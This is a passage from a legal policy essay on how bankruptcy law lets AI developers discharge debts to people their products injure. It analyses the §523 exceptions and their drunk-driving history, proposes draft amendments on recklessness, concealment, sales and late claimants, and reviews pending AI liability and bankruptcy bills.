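The heavy polluters near default also did more to prevent pollution, and their emissions of the chemicals covered by the ruling fell. Emissions of other chemicals did not change, which is good evidence that the ruling caused the drop. The interest rate result is less certain because the first *Apex* decision came seven weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the financial crisis may have hurt heavy polluters more for reasons unrelated to the ruling. Ohlrogge separately studied companies operating only in the Seventh Circuit and found that toxic releases fell by 12% to 30%, according to NYU Law, and that many lenders wrote stricter terms on waste disposal into their loans.

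The higher cost of credit is partly intended by the reform. Under present law, a lender with good collateral can ignore the risk that a chatbot will hurt people, because the lender gets its money back anyway. If victims were paid first, the lender would have reason to ask for test results and require insurance. Companies that make dangerous products would also bear some of the cost of those products through higher interest.

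A bigger weakness is that developers and lenders could arrange their business to avoid the rule. Suppose the hypothetical developer rents $100 million of computer chips instead of borrowing money to buy them. The chips belong to the rental company, which can take them back when the developer fails. The developer then has $200 million of assets and no secured loan, and victims who rank first receive $180 million instead of $280 million. Courts already treat some long leases as disguised loans, but they probably wouldn't treat an ordinary two-year rental as one.

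## Exceptions that would have to be written in

Insurance and higher payment priority help victims when a developer fails. Congress could also change which debts a developer still owes if it survives bankruptcy, prevent a sale from leaving those debts with a seller that has no assets left, and protect people who learn of an injury late.

### Models already in the Code

Congress has several times let a kind of debt survive bankruptcy without requiring proof that the debtor meant to hurt anyone. Most of the examples are in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 523*.

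| Provision | Debt that survives | What the creditor must prove about the debtor |
|---|---|---|
| § 523(a)(6) | Willful and malicious injury | Intent to injure, or substantial certainty of injury |
| § 523(a)(9) | Death or injury from drunk driving, boating or flying | Intoxication that made the driving unlawful |
| § 523(a)(12) | Breaking a promise to regulators to keep a bank capitalized | Malice or recklessness |
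| § 523(a)(20) | Injury from forced labor or trafficking | For someone who knowingly profited from a venture, that they should have known of the crime |
| § 1328(a)(4) | Damages for personal injury or death, in Chapter 13 | Willfulness or malice |

The bank exception dates from 1990 and covers a "malicious or reckless failure" to keep a promise to a regulator. An AI developer that promised a regulator to test every model, and then recklessly skipped the tests, would have behaved in much the same way. The trafficking exception, which Congress added in January 2023, goes further because it includes the phrase "should have known," which is the language of negligence.

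Section 1328(a)(4) applies in Chapter 13, where people with regular income repay part of their debts over three to five years. It covers "willful *or* malicious" injury, so a creditor seems to need to prove only one. That may not help much when the debtor was reckless, since many courts define malice as an intentional wrongful act that necessarily causes injury. The damages must also be "awarded in a civil action", and courts have disagreed about whether the award must come before the bankruptcy. Congress had already faced this timing problem with debts from drunk driving.

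### How Congress dealt with drunk drivers

The committee reports on the 1978 Code rejected earlier cases that had treated "reckless disregard" as willful. In October 1979, Thomas Minihan drank at least five beers, crossed the center line of a Missouri highway and hit Stephen Cassidy's car head-on. A state judge awarded Cassidy $1,003,500. In *Cassidy v. Minihan* (1986), the Eighth Circuit let Minihan discharge the debt because he had been reckless at most and had not meant to hit anyone. The Tenth Circuit took a similar view of drunk driving, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

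In 1982 Senator John Danforth introduced a bill that would have treated drunk-driving injuries as willful and malicious. In 1983 Senator Dennis DeConcini called the existing rule "an unconscionable loophole" and proposed that debts for any "willful, wanton, or reckless injury" survive bankruptcy. Congress enacted an exception in 1984, but only for drunk driving. It did not apply to Cassidy's case, which predated it.

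The 1984 wording preserved a debt only if it arose "from a judgment or consent decree", so a driver could argue that filing for bankruptcy before trial avoided the exception. Timothy Tyler had driven into Ralph Burch in Chicago in 1977, and Burch lost both legs and all ten fingers. Tyler filed for bankruptcy shortly after a state court assigned a trial date. In *Burch v. Tyler* (1989), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the debt survived because a bankruptcy court's own judgment would satisfy the exception. In 1988, the Ninth Circuit had also refused to require a judgment before the filing. Congress removed the phrase about judgments and consent decrees in the *Criminal Victims Protection Act of 1990*, which also extended the exception to Chapter 13.

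Congress took six years to close this gap and another six to fix the wording. It passed the narrow version but not DeConcini's broad one, which suggests that an exception for one dangerous activity is easier to enact than one for recklessness in general. The wording would also matter for AI startups, because they already have reasons to file for bankruptcy before the first verdict, and an exception that depended on an earlier judgment would give them another.

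Norberg counts nine Supreme Court decisions on the exceptions for culpable misconduct and criticizes the Court for its "almost complete aversion to bankruptcy policy". A court with that aversion is unlikely to fill a gap that Congress leaves, so exact wording matters even more.

### Holding reorganized companies to the exceptions

Congress could add the following to § 1141(d), which governs the Chapter 11 discharge:

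> Confirming a plan does not discharge a non-individual debtor from a debt for fraud or willful and malicious injury, to the extent that the debt compensates for actual loss. An injury is willful if someone who managed the relevant part of the business intended it or knew that it was substantially certain. The debtor also remains liable for government fines and penalties, but must first pay its injured creditors in full. These rules do not apply to a separate class of injured creditors that accepts the plan.

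Under this text, the startup whose chief executive orders an AI agent to wipe a rival's servers would still owe the $50 million after bankruptcy, as the engineer who helped already would under current law. "Not an individual" works better than "corporation" because the Code's definition of a corporation excludes limited partnerships. Congress would need to put the same words in § 1192 to end the dispute over subchapter V.

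The change would also remove an oddity in current law. Patterson Belknap's *Case Summaries* describes a ruling that a company could discharge states' consumer fraud claims. The court thought it improper to put the states ahead of the people the company had defrauded, whose claims were dischargeable. If both kinds of claim survived bankruptcy, judges would not have to choose between them.

The main objection to such exceptions, found in the legislative history of the U.S. Code's *§ 1141. Effect of confirmation*, is that a reorganizing company needs a fixed list of liabilities. This objection becomes more serious as more debts survive.

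### How much surviving debt a reorganization can carry

Suppose the invented developer is worth $500 million if it keeps operating, $100 million more than in the earlier examples. After $120 million goes to the lenders and the costs of the case, $380 million is left for $1,180 million of supplier claims and compensatory damages, so each of these creditors gets 32.2 cents on the dollar. Selling the developer's assets piecemeal would still bring $300 million and pay them 15.3 cents.

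If $100 million of the victims' claims survive the discharge, those victims get $32.2 million from the plan, and the company still owes them $67.8 million. The company can pay, but the money comes out of what the other creditors receive, leaving them $280 million of value for $1,080 million of claims, or 25.9 cents on the dollar.

Most of the cost therefore falls on other victims. Of the extra $67.8 million, $56.5 million comes from people with claims for carelessness or recklessness and $11.3 million from suppliers, so victims as a whole gain only $11.3 million.

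If all $1,000 million of the victims' claims survive, the plan pays them $322 million and the company still owes $678 million, which is more than it is worth. Under section 1129(a)(11), a judge can confirm a plan only if the company is unlikely to need liquidation or another reorganization soon afterwards, so this plan fails. If the developer then closes and its assets are sold piecemeal, the victims get $152.5 million, almost $170 million less than the plan would have paid them, even though the exception was meant to protect them.

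| Claims that survive | Their holders eventually get | Other unsecured creditors get |
|---|---|---|
| None | No such holders | 32.2 cents |
| $100m | 100 cents | 25.9 cents |
| $236m | 100 cents | 15.3 cents |
| $1,000m | 15.3 cents, after the plan fails | 15.3 cents |

In this example, above $236 million, a fifth of the total, the other creditors would do better in a liquidation, and any one of them who voted against the plan could block it.

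These figures assume that the $600 million of punitive damages and penalties receives nothing and does not survive the bankruptcy. If $250 million of it were fines that survived with a right to immediate payment, only $130 million would be left for everyone else, less than the $180 million they would share in a liquidation. The draft therefore makes fines wait. Even then, investors may avoid a company that owes a large fine out of its future profits, so Congress might reasonably leave fines out of the exceptions.

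One reply to the feasibility problem is that the exception would deter deliberate harm. That argument is stronger when the owners keep the company, as they can in subchapter V. It is weaker in an ordinary reorganization, where the owners usually lose their shares anyway and the surviving debts fall on the creditors who replace them. Lenders might ask more questions before they lend, but other creditors, such as office furniture suppliers, have little influence over a chatbot's safety filter. Congress could limit the exception to cases in which the old owners keep a stake.

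Bargaining is a better answer. Victims who know that a liquidation would pay them $152.5 million have no reason to insist on $1,000 million. They could give up the exception in return for a payment larger than the liquidation would bring, or for shares that would be valuable if one of the developer's models succeeded. In the example, they could get up to about $352.5 million if the suppliers agreed to take no more than they would receive in a liquidation.

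A thousand families cannot easily make that deal individually, because each gains by holding out while the others settle. The last sentence of the draft therefore lets a class decide by the ordinary Chapter 11 vote, which requires two-thirds of the voting claims by amount and more than half by number. The class must contain only people for whom the debts owed to them would survive. Otherwise, a larger group with ordinary negligence claims could vote the protection away.

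### Reckless release of a dangerous system

Holding companies to the existing exceptions would not help most people whom AI products injure, because *Geiger* puts recklessness outside the exception for willful injury. A new exception could read:

> A discharge does not release a debtor from a debt for death, serious physical injury or serious damage to property that an AI system caused, if the debtor's managers knew that the system posed a substantial and unjustified risk of that harm, or deliberately avoided finding out, and still released it or kept it running.

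This would probably cover the startup that launched its companion chatbot after predicting about ten serious injuries a month, but it would not cover a developer whose careful tests missed the danger. The standard already appears in § 522(q)'s limit on home protection, which refers to "willful or reckless misconduct" that causes serious injury or death, as the practice guide *Section 9.80 Discharge of Debtor Upon Confirmation* notes.

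But Ramakrishnan warns that liability in general discourages testing, and this exception could do the same. If knowing of the danger were enough to trigger the exception, a startup that tested its chatbot and found it dangerous would still owe its victims after bankruptcy, while one that never tested an equally dangerous chatbot would not.

The words "deliberately avoided finding out" cover the worst version of this problem, such as a founder who orders staff not to run a test, but not a company that never thought to test. "Should have known", as in the trafficking exception, would cover that company, but it would also preserve debts arising from ordinary carelessness.

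Congress could avoid asking about anyone's state of mind by copying the drunk-driving exception more closely. A victim of drunk driving has to prove that the driver was unlawfully intoxicated, but not what the driver knew about the danger. The equivalent for AI would be an exception for debts from harm caused by a system that the developer released without legally required tests. This exception would reward testing, and a missing test would be much easier to prove than a state of mind. But it depends on a law that requires tests, and California's and New York's frontier AI statutes cover only the largest developers.

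An exception for recklessness would also make the feasibility problem worse. If 60% of the victims' claims against the hypothetical developer were for recklessness, $600 million in claims would survive the bankruptcy, far more than the $236 million the reorganization could carry. For companies, the exception would be workable only with a class vote, or if it applied only when the owners kept the business.

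### Hiding safety evidence from regulators

The fraud exception applies only if the debtor obtained something by deception. A developer that gives a regulator a false incident report may obtain nothing except time. If the product then hurts a stranger, the false report usually doesn't affect whether the developer's debt to that person is discharged.

Congress has treated concealment as a reason to refuse a discharge before. An individual who destroys financial records or lies to the bankruptcy court can lose the whole Chapter 7 discharge, even without gaining any money. A narrower rule for safety evidence could be:

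> A discharge does not release a debtor from a debt for harm that an AI system caused if, before the harm, the debtor knowingly withheld, falsified or destroyed evidence of the danger, and the law required the debtor to give that evidence to a government agency. This exception does not apply if the debtor proves that timely disclosure would not have prevented the harm.

Suppose a startup learns in January that its dosing tool misreads patients' weights. It must by law report the fault by February, but its managers conceal the fault until September. The tool injures 12 patients before the February deadline and 30 between then and September. Only the debts to the later 30 patients could survive bankruptcy, because the concealment cannot have caused the earlier injuries.

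Developers might object that a late form could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, but the word "knowingly" and the link to a particular danger exclude most paperwork mistakes. The burden of proof on causation is harder on developers, because nobody can be sure what an agency would have done with a report it never received. Still, it seems fair that the company that created this uncertainty should bear it.

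This exception would also offset some of the harm that a recklessness exception could do to openness, because a manager tempted to hide a bad test result would face a separate penalty for concealing it. But it wouldn't cover developers that the law doesn't require to report, which today include most startups. To cover them, Congress would have to create a reporting duty first or apply the exception to false voluntary reports.

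### Debts that a sale leaves behind

These exceptions would have little effect if a company could avoid them by selling its business, as Character.AI's maker proposes to do in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. If an exception bound only the seller and not the buyer, people who were harmed would keep their claims, but only against a company with no assets left to pay them.

The buyer's protection comes from § 363, so the change belongs there:

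> If the buyer of a business will continue it, the sale does not bar a claim against the buyer for a debt that would survive the seller's discharge, unless the court sets aside enough of the price to pay that debt.

Under the draft, a buyer would be liable only if victims showed that the law outside bankruptcy treats it as responsible for the seller's debts. The draft also exempts piecemeal sales, so a company that buys a failed developer's chips would not inherit claims over the developer's chatbot.

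Buyers would pay less for a business that came with old debts. If the invented developer's business were worth $500 million free of claims, a buyer facing $100 million of surviving claims would offer about $400 million. If the victims with those claims collect from the buyer and take nothing from the estate, the other creditors get 25.9 cents on the dollar, the same amount as in a reorganization. That is an advantage of the rule, since the developer could no longer avoid the exceptions by choosing a sale.

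Fear of unknown claims could push the price down further, as the earlier sale examples showed. Setting aside part of the price is meant to prevent this. The buyer pays the full $500 million, the court reserves $100 million for the victims whose claims would survive, and the buyer takes the business free of those claims. But if the judge's estimate is too low, those victims bear the shortfall. A fair compromise might be to keep the buyer liable for dangers that it knew about and the court did not.

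A sale would be impossible if the surviving debts came to $1 billion, because nobody would pay for the business as a whole and a reserve large enough to cover the debts would exceed the price. The class vote is therefore as necessary in a sale as in a reorganization.

### Later victims who had no notice

Chapter 11 has fewer written exceptions for lack of notice when the debtor is a company than bankruptcy law has for other debtors. For an individual, § 523(a)(3) can preserve a debt that the debtor left off the official list if the creditor did not learn of the case in time. A city's discharge does not cover creditors who had neither notice nor actual knowledge of the case, according to the summary of § 944 by PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal statutes. Section 1141(d)(1) contains no such exception for companies, so creditors who did not know of a company's case have to rely on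 the Constitution.

The Constitution's due process guarantee protects unknown creditors and people with future claims unevenly. ABI's *§ 1141(d)*, a page of case summaries, reports that a New York bankruptcy court ruled in May 2025 that the crypto lender Celsius had discharged an "unknown" creditor's claims because a published notice was enough. It also reports a Louisiana ruling, in Babcock & Wilcox's case, that a plan's wording could not avoid the due process analysis for future claims.

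Congress could set a clearer rule:

> A discharge or sale does not bar the claim of an injured person who did not know of the case in time to take part, unless the debtor sent that person a direct message describing the danger. The person may recover the percentage that similar creditors received.

The percentage limit answers the most serious objection, that late victims could bankrupt the company again. It also prevents somebody who discovers an injury in 2028 from collecting in full when victims who filed on time got about a third of their losses. If the reorganized developer paid 32.2 cents on the dollar, a late victim with a $2 million loss would receive $644,000. Fifty such victims would cost the company $32.2 million instead of $100 million.

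The limit should apply only to injuries already suffered when the bankruptcy case was open. A patient harmed by an open-weight model that a clinic downloaded after the bankruptcy generally had no claim that the discharge could release, so the draft should not reduce what that patient can recover.

A chatbot company that has its past users' email addresses can send each of them a detailed warning at trivial cost. A manufacturer that sells through shops would find this much harder, and should be able to set up a fund for late claims instead. A liquidating company would have to set up such a fund, since it will have no money later. Reserving that money would delay part of the payment to people who need it now.

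### Proof, deadlines and who decides

The new exceptions should not need a stricter standard of proof than the old ones. In *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), investors had won a fraud verdict against Garner, who then filed for bankruptcy and argued that they had to prove the fraud again by "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a creditor needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, the standard called preponderance of the evidence. It doubted that Congress would have favored giving people who commit fraud a fresh start over protecting their victims. A company has a weaker argument for a stricter standard than Garner did, because it has no personal fresh start to protect.

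The 60-day deadline for claims of fraud and willful injury is a bigger problem, although Castel notes that creditors must get at least 30 days' notice of it. The Hawker Beechcraft case shows that even people with lawyers can easily miss it. The official notice gave the date of the creditors' meeting, June 26, 2012, but left the deadline blank, to be announced later. The whistleblowers sued on September 27, about a month after the 60 days ran out. The bankruptcy judge held that they could have worked out the deadline themselves, and most of their case survived only because Castel reversed that ruling.

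Drunk-driving debts have no such deadline, since § 523(c) does not list them. The new exceptions should be left off too, so that a family would not have to prove, within two months of learning about the bankruptcy, what a developer's managers knew. To give investors some certainty, Congress could require creditors who received a direct warning to file a one-page notice before the vote on the plan. The judge could then estimate how much debt was likely to survive when deciding whether the plan was feasible.

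Leaving the exceptions off the § 523(c) list would also let the court that tries the injury case decide whether the debt survives. That is usually better for victims, who can have a jury decide what managers knew and can avoid a second trial. If the issue comes back to the bankruptcy court, the earlier verdict may settle it. Under Texas law, however, the facts must have been essential to the first judgment, according to a summary of a 2015 ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Texas.

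That requirement could defeat plaintiffs who don't plan for it. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million for negligence and also finds that the company was reckless. If the award did not depend on recklessness, the company could argue that the finding doesn't bind it. The family should therefore ask for damages that require recklessness, such as punitive damages, even though the draft for companies would preserve only compensation.

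### Rules for AI or for every company

The fraud and willful injury exceptions should apply to every company that reorganizes, not just AI developers. Rules that stop evasive sales and protect people without notice should also cover every company. The reasons for these rules have nothing to do with AI, and deliberate harm is no more forgivable when a company does it with a truck than with a model.

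An AI-only rule would also be hard to define. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill on liability for AI products, covers any software that uses machine learning to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of goals. That definition would include a spam filter and a car's automatic braking. If a carmaker recklessly sold both faulty braking software and a faulty ignition switch, its debts to people hurt by the software might survive bankruptcy, but its debts to people hurt by the switch would not.

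Whether to make an exception for recklessness is harder to decide. A general exception would affect every trucking company and hospital, with unpredictable results for reorganizations. In 1984 Congress made an exception for a single activity, and it has since added exceptions for others, such as trafficking. In 2000 Senator Charles Schumer proposed preserving debts for violence against abortion clinics, but § 523(a) still has no such exception.

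AI has some features that would justify applying the exception to it first. One bad decision can reach millions of users within a day, and the company that runs the system often has records of what its tests found, though a drugmaker may have equally good records of its trials. The stronger reason to start with one industry is that Congress could see how lenders and courts responded before extending the exception to others.

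### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects, without changing the Bankruptcy Code. More plaintiffs would probably win under it, but a reorganizing developer could still discharge most of the damages it owed them. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

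The bill's one provision for insolvency, section 302, allows a court to hold the deployer (whoever uses or operates the system) liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent. A patient could then recover from the clinic that used a bankrupt startup's dosing tool. The clinic could seek reimbursement from the startup, but as an unsecured creditor it would recover only a small fraction of what it was owed. The rule would not help a user of Character.AI, because the company that developed the chatbot also operated it.

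The bill might help victims a little against buyers. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" the system, so after a bankruptcy sale a victim could argue that the buyer is now the developer. But it is unclear whether the buyer would then be liable for a design it did not choose, and nothing in the bill overrides a sale free and clear.

Durbin and Hawley also joined Senator Whitehouse in April 2026 to introduce the *Consumer Protection and Corporate Accountability in Bankruptcy Act of 2026*. Bloomberg Government's *‘Texas Two-Step’ Bankruptcy Tactic Targeted Again by Lawmakers* (2026) gives the bill numbers as S. 4346 and H.R. 8393, and notes that lawmakers tried a similar bill in 2024. The 2026 bill would require courts to treat a filing as bad faith if the debtor had been through a divisional merger in the previous four years. It would also let victims keep suing the parent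 company during the bankruptcy case if the harm affected at least 100 people and came from a product, material or substance.

This would make it much harder for an AI developer to copy Johnson & Johnson. But the bill adds no exceptions to discharge, and one of its tests may be too broad. A court would have to find bad faith if "a purpose or effect" of the filing was to gain a tactical litigation advantage. Every bankruptcy halts lawsuits, so a judge who read those words literally might dismiss the case of an honest, insolvent developer. Its victims would then again have to compete to collect before the money ran out. The American Tort Reform Association's *Congressional Hearing on Bankruptcy to Address Mass Tort Litigation* defends Chapter 11 as sometimes "the only viable process" for handling such claims, which is a reasonable objection to this test even though it does little to justify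 the Texas two-step.

The bill closest to the amendments proposed here is the *Closing Bankruptcy Loopholes for Child Predators Act of 2026*, which Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced in April. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Bill Aims to Restrict Chapter 11 in Sex Abuse Cases* (2026) describes it as a response to organizations, including corporations and nonprofits, that use bankruptcy to resolve child sexual abuse claims. Under the bill, no person or company could discharge a debt for the abuse of a minor if it was directly responsible or "acted with gross negligence" regarding the child's safety. The bill would also keep such claims out of subchapter V.

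Some AI harms might qualify. The bill defines abuse by a list of crimes that includes producing abuse images, enticing a minor and, for online services, failing to report abuse material. If an image generator's operator knew that users were making such images of real children and did not report them, its debts to those children might survive bankruptcy. A chatbot's sexual conversation with a 14-year-old is harder to bring under the bill, because the enticement law applies only to a person who acts knowingly, and the company's staff may never have seen the chat.

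Even where the bill applies, it restricts what the debtor can discharge and does not mention sales under § 363. A developer could still sell its business free of the children's claims and leave the children with a share of the sale price.
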